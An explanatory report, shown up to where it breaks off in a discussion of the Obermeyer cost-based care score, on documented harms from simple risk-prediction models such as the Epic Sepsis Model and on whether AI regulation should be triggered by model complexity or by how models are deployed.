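# Serious harms from simple statistical models and what they imply for complexity-based oversight

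## Simple models, risk scores and what it means to regulate by complexity

A simple statistical model is a prediction rule with few inputs or a plain functional form, such as a points score, a fixed formula or a logistic regression. Parole boards, hospitals, lenders and benefit offices have used such rules for about a century, usually to produce a risk score, a number used to rank people by their estimated chance of an outcome. Several of the best-documented harms from automated prediction came from simple models, including a logistic regression for detecting sepsis, a formula for kidney function, a three-factor fraud profile in the Netherlands and an Australian rule that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income.

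*One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) observed that many official definitions of AI seem written to describe complex deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers. Rules based on such definitions make a system's complexity the trigger for a legal duty or review. The harms from simple models raise the question of whether complexity should be the trigger, or whether the law should look at how people use a model. These cases were selected from a large field because the models failed, so they cannot show how often simple models do harm. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that medicine alone had produced nearly 250,000 articles developing prediction models by 2024.

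### From a regression to a points score

Risk scores are older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors and used the total to predict success on parole. Of the prisoners with the best scores, 98% succeeded, compared with 24% of those with the worst. In 1952 the Apgar score for newborns brought the same method into medicine. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) groups both with CHADS₂, a stroke score for people with an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for a past stroke.

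Burgess gave every point the same weight. Cardiology began using fitted weights with the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study whose director, William Kannel, coined the term "risk factors" in 1961. According to *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment* (2022), a statement of the American Society for Preventive Cardiology, Framingham used logistic regression to produce the field's first risk equations with several variables.

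Logistic regression estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input x by a coefficient b, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

An invented model predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Its three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, are whether the patient is 75 or over, whether they take ten or more medicines, and whether they have had another hospital stay in the past six months. In this example, past records yield a constant of −3 and coefficients of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. For an 80-year-old with a recent stay and fewer than ten medicines, z is −3 + 0.5 + 1.2 = −1.3, and p is 21%. The form is plain in the sense that a recent stay multiplies the odds of return by e^1.2, about 3.3, whatever the patient's age or number of medicines.

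Few people can calculate an exponential at a bedside, so score builders round the coefficients. *AutoScore* (2020), a program for generating clinical scores, divides every coefficient by the smallest one and rounds to the nearest whole number. Here the division gives 1, 1.6 and 2.4, which round to 1, 2 and 2 points.

| Inputs present | Probability from the regression | Points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
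| Age | 8% | 1 |
| Medicines | 10% | 2 |
| Recent stay | 14% | 2 |
| Age and medicines | 15% | 3 |
| Age and recent stay | 21% | 3 |
| Medicines and recent stay | 27% | 4 |
| All of them | 38% | 5 |

The points keep patients in order but lose some of the differences in risk, so patients at 10% and 14% get the same score. Cruder rounding loses more information. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a regression with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which plain rounding turns into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the inputs no longer affect the score. Grouping inputs such as age into bands also loses detail. *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* (2016) explains that the Framingham method treats everyone from 30 to 39 as 34.5 years old.

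A risk score affects patients only when someone attaches an action to it. If the hospital phones every patient with three points or more, a patient at 15% gets a call and a patient at 14% does not. Choosing that threshold requires weighing the consequences of acting unnecessarily against those of failing to act, and the regression cannot make that judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing advanced surgery at an estimated risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5%, which accepts up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to three for every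 two. The number of women sent to advanced surgery could therefore vary widely even when hospitals use the same model.

### How to tell whether a score works

The most common measure of a risk score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it does not detect some gross errors. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although every woman with cancer would appear to have almost no risk. They also hold that no AUROC, however high, is enough on its own to make a model useful.

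The other measures require a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It matters most to people who have been flagged, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 people of whom half are cases, it flags 4,000 cases and 500 others, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are cases, is 89%. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are cases, the same model flags 80 cases and 990 others, and its positive predictive value is about 7%. This is a practical problem because, as *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from European specialists in medical imaging, notes, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use groups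 in which about half the patients have the disease.

When an outcome is rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 sets of rules and weighted scores for 34 rare diseases on British general-practice records. Median specificity was 99.9966%, but median positive predictive value, adjusted for how rare the diseases are, was about 3%. The team, which includes the company behind the tool, considers this workable because the median algorithm flags fewer than four patients in 100,000 and a flag only asks a doctor to look again. If each flag instead stopped a benefit payment, the same predictive value would mean that about 97 of every 100 people flagged lost the payment wrongly.

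All of these figures can look better on the data used to build the model than on other data. The remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on people and sites other than those it was built on. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, 14 of 109 articles presenting a new regression model reported doing this.

### What "complex" can mean

Complexity is how large or intricate a model is, and there are at least three ways to measure it. The first is the number of inputs and parameters. The readmission model has three inputs and four parameters, while a large language model has billions of parameters. The second is functional form. A logistic regression adds up fixed contributions, whereas gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. As a result, the effect of one input in the boosted model may depend on several others and may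 rise and then fall. The third is training compute, the number of calculations used to fit the model.

The measures often agree, but they can classify the same model differently. A logistic regression with 50,000 inputs is simple in form but has many parameters. Conversely, *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) argues that a billion-parameter model can be effectively simple if its structure prevents it from using most of its capacity. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains increasingly to refinement after the main training run and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to model size alone. A law that regulates "complex" models without specifying a measure leaves the courts to choose one.

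Complexity is also different from opacity, the inability of affected people or reviewers to see how a model works. Publishing every parameter of a language model would not let anyone read off why it gave a particular answer, but a ten-line formula can also be opaque if it is kept as a trade secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that outside analysts had to guess how COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, used age, and argues that a wrong guess led the news organisation ProPublica to a wrong conclusion about race. Simple models can also be opaque without being trade secrets. Only 37 of the 109 regression articles in Arshi and colleagues' sample presented the final model, so readers could not check most of these models, even though models of this kind can in principle be checked by hand.

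### The case for a complexity trigger

One good reason to worry more about complex models is that they are harder to inspect. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states as a theorem that a fully accurate explanation of a model must be as complex as the shortest possible description of that model, and that any much simpler explanation must contain substantial error. This limits what a regulator can ask for. It is less of an obstacle for somebody who wants to know why one application was refused, because an explanation of how the model behaves near that case can be far shorter than an explanation of the whole model.

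Complex models may also behave less predictably when conditions change. Lukas compared a neural network with a logistic regression at predicting death in 68,546 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2019. The network's AUROC fell from 0.954 on its training distribution to 0.760 on later data, while the regression's started at 0.733, dipped to 0.716 and ended at 0.739. Lukas counts this in the regression's favour because its score moved less, but the network still ranked the later patients slightly better, and part of its fall may be ordinary overfitting (learning the accidents of the training data) rather than a change in the hospital. The pattern was similar on public loan records, where a deep learning model lost 0.039 between the earlier and later periods, gradient-boosted trees lost 0.020, and a regression with eight inputs gained 0.020. These results support the claim that a complex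 model's early test scores are a poor guide to its later ones, but they don't show that the simpler model serves people better.

Models also differ in how many things they can do. The readmission regression produces one number about one outcome. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems can summarise text, generate images and write computer code, and developers increasingly connect them to tools that let them act with much less human oversight. Nobody can list all the uses of such a system when it is released, so a rule that applies only after a particular use appears may come too late. The case for a trigger based on size or compute is strongest for these systems.

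These reasons for scrutinising complex models do not justify exempting simple ones. The argument for exemption is administrative. O'Shaughnessy recounts how New York City set up a task force in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had narrowed its ambitions to defining which systems should face oversight. A narrow definition avoids such disputes, and O'Shaughnessy grants that it makes rules easier to enforce and obey, but still recommends starting broad and narrowing only where enforcement requires it or where a harm is peculiar to complex systems. O'Shaughnessy's example of a simple system causing harm is Britain's exam grading in 2020. Regulators used decades-old statistical methods to derive pupils' grades from teacher assessments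 and historical data, which led to problems of bias that people usually associate with far more complex systems.

### The rival triggers

The main alternatives to regulating by complexity depend on how an institution uses a model. One is deployment autonomy, the extent to which a model's output takes effect without a person deciding. It is low if a nurse sees the readmission score beside the rest of the file, higher if the software books the call unless somebody cancels it, and complete if a low score cancels a follow-up appointment without anyone reviewing it. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, uses a trigger of this kind. Its rules cover computation that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to an account in the National Law Review, calculators and spreadsheets can fall under the rules if they replace human decisions, so the rules can exclude an ordinary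 spreadsheet without any test of complexity.

Kaminski notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that proposed laws typically characterise AI as software with autonomy, which makes autonomy a feature of the program. Deployment autonomy depends instead on the office that runs the program, so a one-line formula can have as much of it as a neural network.

Scale here means the number of people whose treatment depends on one model, not the size of the model. A hundred caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single formula applied to a million files makes the same mistake in every file of the same type.

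A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change the outcomes or data that people later use to train or judge it. If an agency investigates only the claimants its model flags, it will find fraud only among them, and a new model fitted to those findings will flag the same sort of people again. Such loops are close to another meaning of "complexity". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) uses the word only for systems of people and institutions that adapt to one another, and argues that such complexity does not arise from scale alone. In that usage, a very simple model can be part of a complex system.

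The last alternative is the stakes of the decision, meaning what a person can lose and how easily the loss can be undone. Laws that sort AI systems by risk depend on this kind of judgment, and Kaminski warns that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify and poorly on the rest. Complexity, at least in some senses, is easier to quantify, because a regulator can count parameters or estimate training compute before anyone has used the model. Scale and feedback depend on what institutions later do with the model, and an agency can raise deployment autonomy at any time, without changing the model, by telling its staff to stop checking its outputs.

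## The Epic Sepsis Model and its more complex successor

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss some cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and that 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems use electronic health record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that searches those records for early sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic released a more complex version in 2022, and researchers have since compared the two on the same patients.

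### A regression trained on clinicians' reactions

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. During fitting, a penalty on large coefficients keeps them near zero unless the data strongly support larger ones. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built the model on pooled records from three health care organizations. The coefficients are fixed, so every hospital gets the same formula. Several times an hour, the software uses each patient's latest data to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

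The model is deployed with little autonomy. At a hospital that Aquino described in *CAP Today*, a score of 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward triggered a pop-up warning. The clinician then judged whether the symptoms fitted sepsis before opening the standard set of orders, so no patient got antibiotics because of the score alone.

The model's problems began with what it was built to predict. Epic defined sepsis as any case that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. He also pointed out that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, but an alert is meant to help with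 the sepsis they overlook.

Epic also included antibiotics among the inputs. A prescription could therefore raise the score of a patient whose doctor was already treating the infection.

### The first large outside test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not.

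| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 12% of which involved sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. Picking the same number of hospitalizations at random would have caught about 460 cases, just over half as many as the model caught.

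Even the figure of 843 overstates the model's usefulness, because only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. These were the patients an alert could have helped most. Counting only them, there was one potentially useful warning for every 38 hospitalizations with alerts.

The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The Michigan team had used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came too late to help. Later evidence suggests that the definition affected the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry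 and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cull and colleagues at another hospital, which judged version 1 against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The hospitals differed too, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

### How clinicians' suspicion leaked into the score

Suppose a doctor is worried about a feverish patient and orders a blood culture and antibiotics at noon. The model uses these orders as inputs, and at 12:15 its score rises above the alert threshold. At 1:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If a test compares only the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met, the model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the outcome reaches the model through its inputs.

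Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's apparent performance came from such cases. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They used the highest score each patient reached before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
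| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The last cut-off makes so much difference because clinicians usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to check for sepsis). A cut-off at the blood culture order alone lowered the AUROC to 0.53, whereas a cut-off at the fluids order left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so a culture order gives the model a good deal of information about their suspicions.

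Part of the fall may reflect scarce data, because a patient's record contains less early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a second penalized regression that excluded clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell by 0.15 over the same interval. Scarce data may therefore account for more than half of version 1's drop, and leakage is a likely cause of the rest.

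The simpler regression did almost as well as Epic's model on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. Like Epic's model, it was close to chance when only predictions made before clinicians' first orders were counted. Removing the leaky inputs did not produce a good early warning, at least with those data. The Michigan studies also used data from the same hospital and overlapping years, so the second examines the first's findings more closely but does not independently confirm them.

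### False alarms and local validation

Results elsewhere were mixed but rarely good. The public health system in Harris County, Texas, began using version 1 in December 2022, the year after the Michigan team published. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments during 2023. Alerts appeared in 7,183 visits, and the patient developed sepsis within six hours in 550 of those, a positive predictive value of 7.6%, or about 13 alerts for each case. Sensitivity over the same six hours was 14.7%.

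Counting the whole hospital stay raises these figures to 31% and 41%. The additional detections often gave no advance warning, since half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the patients, most of them Hispanic or Black and many of them poor, differed from those whose data Epic had used to build the model.

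Performance also varied between hospitals that used the same formula. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's results. It needs to validate the model locally, by testing it on its own patients before staff depend on the alerts and again as its patients and practices change.

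The main harm from false alarms is alert fatigue. Staff who see many useless pop-ups start to dismiss them by habit, and may dismiss a true warning too. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% might reasonably balance fatigue against better decisions. Version 1 was far below that in both Michigan and Houston. Hospitals could raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but the model already missed most sepsis cases at a threshold of 6.

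Epic responds that the older methods were worse. Many hospitals screen for sepsis with the SIRS criteria (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), a checklist that treats two or more abnormal results among temperature, pulse, breathing and white-cell count as a warning. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director cites a company analysis in which version 1 was more sensitive than common scoring methods such as SIRS and alerted for 27% fewer patients. The director adds that UCHealth, a Colorado health system, had 19% fewer alerts with version 1 than with the Modified Early Warning Score, another scoring method.

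The SIRS figure comes from the vendor, and it depends on the definition of sepsis as much as Epic's reported AUROC did. But the claim is plausible. SIRS is a checklist that weighs each sign equally and ignores the rest of the record. It is simpler than version 1, but its simplicity does not protect nurses from false alarms. A hospital that dropped version 1 after reading the Michigan results and went back to SIRS might have made its alerts worse.

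### Version 2

In November 2022 Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model. It has 66 inputs, drawn from 900 candidates, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Unlike version 1, it can give a fast pulse little weight just after surgery and a lot of weight when blood pressure is falling.

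Epic also changed the model's target to Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients before they switch it on.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model at four American health systems. All four had used version 1 for their alerts and kept it running without alerts after they moved to version 2, so both models scored the same patients. The study covered 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. For a fair comparison, the team set each model's threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

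Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. Staff had to evaluate about four to eight patients to find one case of sepsis, whereas they would have had to evaluate about seven to fourteen with version 1.

| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
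|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The excluded cases are patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score at that stage because it is too unstable. If Michigan's excluded patients count as cases the model could not flag, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. This drop is less serious than it looks, because an alert would have had little time to help someone who was septic within an hour of arrival. Hospitals should still know that the software offers no reliable score for these patients.

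Local validation is still necessary because equivalent thresholds differ between hospitals. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss many cases or be overwhelmed by alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but only the third-best positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarest there.

Version 2's live alerts gave it an advantage in the comparison, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help define a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

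A test in which nobody saw the scores supports them. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, after training it on about 250,000 earlier ones. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use to track sepsis nationally. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21% of all encounters. Its positive predictive value at that threshold was 11% for Sepsis-3 and 6 to 7% for the other two definitions, and it did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

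These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.63 from 2021, but most of the patients were easier to rank. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The side-by-side comparison at the four health systems is a much better guide to the improvement than comparing version 2 with the 2021 Michigan results.

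Version 2 also seems less dependent on clinicians' suspicion. At the four health systems, moving the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered its AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no significant loss overall, though in their Sepsis-3 results a cut-off at the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The new target still depends on clinicians' suspicion, because Sepsis-3, as these teams computed it, identifies a suspected infection by a culture and antibiotics. A patient whom every doctor overlooked would therefore not count as a case, and tests of this kind cannot show whether the model would have found that patient.

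### One score per patient or one score per moment

The headline figures for version 2 all use only the highest score from each hospital stay. Nurses and doctors instead see a series of scores and have to decide each time whether to act. At the four health systems, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next twelve hours.

Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of evaluating version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at three hospitals near Boston, using the model as Epic ships it, without local training. When they evaluated it by patient, its AUROC was 0.86 and its positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

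They argue that the per-patient method is biased in the model's favour. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For other patients, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays are usually short, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The hourly method's results depend on the length of the window and are harder to translate into clinical terms, but they come closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

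Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first to reduce alert fatigue. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute that follows can cover the hours when a warning would have helped. In this simulation, the hospital's settings removed most of the model's predictive skill, and no measure of the model's complexity takes those settings into account.

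### Why the trees cannot take all the credit

Version 2 is more complex than the first version and performs better. Epic changed the target, the inputs and the training data at the same time as the functional form, and any of these changes could have improved the results by itself, so the improvement is not good evidence that complexity helped.

The difference in training targets probably mattered a good deal. Version 1 was trained to predict billing codes and clinicians' reactions, but the four health systems judged it on Sepsis-3, which version 2 had been trained to predict. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition of sepsis moved one model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

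Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 1 may have performed poorly in part because its inputs included antibiotic use, and that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about method. Dutta and colleagues still list medicines given to patients among version 2's inputs, so the new version may have reduced its reliance on treatment data without ending it.

The effect of local training is harder to assess because all four health systems trained version 2 on their own patients, so their study does not show how it would have done without local training. The hospitals near Boston used the model without local training, and its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls within the range of the locally trained ones. This suggests that local training is not the main source of the gain. But the hourly AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found for individual scores over an eight-hour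 horizon. Different hospitals and methods of calculation could explain that gap just as well as the lack of local training.

A fair test of whether complexity helps would fit a new penalized regression to Sepsis-3, using version 2's inputs and each hospital's own records, and compare it with the trees on the same patients. None of these studies did this. I would not be surprised if the trees predicted better, because the signs of sepsis depend on one another, but their advantage could be much smaller than the gap in performance between versions 1 and 2.

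Wong, Currey and colleagues note that version 2's AUROC is generally lower than the figures reported for newer sepsis models such as COMPOSER, which uses deep learning. But those figures come from other hospitals and patients, so the comparison is inconclusive.

A rule that applied only to complex models would nevertheless have covered version 2 and exempted version 1, which performed worse and which more organizations were using. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organizations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2 in May 2025. It told Wong, Currey and colleagues that by August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organizations still had version 1.

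There is still a case for scrutinizing version 2 more closely. Local training gives each customer a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of performance at another. But version 1's performance also varied widely, even though its formula was the same everywhere, so both versions needed local validation.

The old version's continued use also matters to a dispute over the evidence as a whole. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the researchers, from Northwell Health in New York, found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested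 its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model had done well at four health systems, and that it already advises customers to validate models locally.

The reply is fair about version 2, because the search for studies ended in August 2025 and two of the three earlier outside tests that Tuttle and colleagues list appeared in 2026. It is less useful to a hospital that still runs version 1, for which 0.65 remains a reasonable summary.

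### Poor performance, harm and benefit

None of these studies identified a patient whom either version injured. Version 1 missed 1,709 cases at Michigan, but doctors did not miss all of them. In the later Michigan data, 94% of all patients with sepsis, flagged or not, had at least one order that suggested treatment. The validations do show that version 1 ranked patients poorly, warned late and produced many false alarms.

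Kamran and colleagues mention that this could cause harm through unnecessary antibiotics, less attention to patients the model had not flagged, and delays if clinicians came to rely on it. These fears are reasonable, but the validations did not compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts, so they could not measure such harm. The sepsis model is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to test before wide adoption than of injury to patients.

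Some studies did measure outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite one by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital turned on version 1's alerts than before. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result has a high potential for bias, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and an alert may lead staff to record milder cases. For example, if 100 patients a year are recorded as having sepsis and 20 of them die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then start to record 50 milder cases a year as well, and one of those patients dies, the rate falls to 14% even though the alerts saved no one.

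The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomized study of version 1 that Tarabichi and colleagues ran in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, from August to December 2019. Randomization avoids the problem of a changing mix of patients. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the final analysis covered 598 patients. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 of them, and the software recorded the alerts for the other 313 without showing them.

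PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. An extra day and a half is a substantial benefit for a patient, if it holds up in larger trials at other hospitals.

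The trial's result is compatible with the poor validations. According to Case Western Reserve University, the alerts went to pharmacists as well as physicians, and if the team suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. The trial therefore tested the model together with a person whose job was to act on its alerts, and it cannot separate their effects. The model may also work better on emergency patients than it did on Michigan's inpatients. Currey and Tarabichi later measured an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital. Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 measured its effect on patients' outcomes, so the randomized evidence of benefit is still for the simpler model.

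## Two clinical formulas that gave Black patients less care

Epic's first sepsis model often ranked patients badly. A model can also predict its target accurately and still direct care to the wrong people if the target is a poor proxy for what matters. This happened with a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, because the score predicted medical costs instead of illness. Although the score did not use race, Black patients had to be sicker than other patients to qualify for the same care. Standard formulas for kidney function included a multiplier that raised the estimate for every Black patient, so Black patients needed worse test results than other patients to qualify for the same care.

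### A score that predicted costs

Care-management programs give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses to coordinate their treatment and reserve extra primary care appointments for them. Because these programs are expensive, health systems and insurers use risk scores to decide whom to enroll. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they try to predict who will need care, which is easier than predicting who would benefit from the program. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

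*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment in its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the program would help.

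The score may not have come from a simple model. The article does not give its functional form, and insurance claims can supply a very large number of inputs. The case is still relevant because the researchers traced the score's error to the choice of target, a choice developers have to make for every kind of model.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

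To estimate the effect on enrollment, the team simulated a ranking without this gap. They compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

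These percentages are the share of patients above the threshold who were Black. They do not mean that 17.7% of Black patients got help. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which no model can know in advance, so the 46.5% measures the size of the gap and does not predict what a better score would achieve.

The score predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

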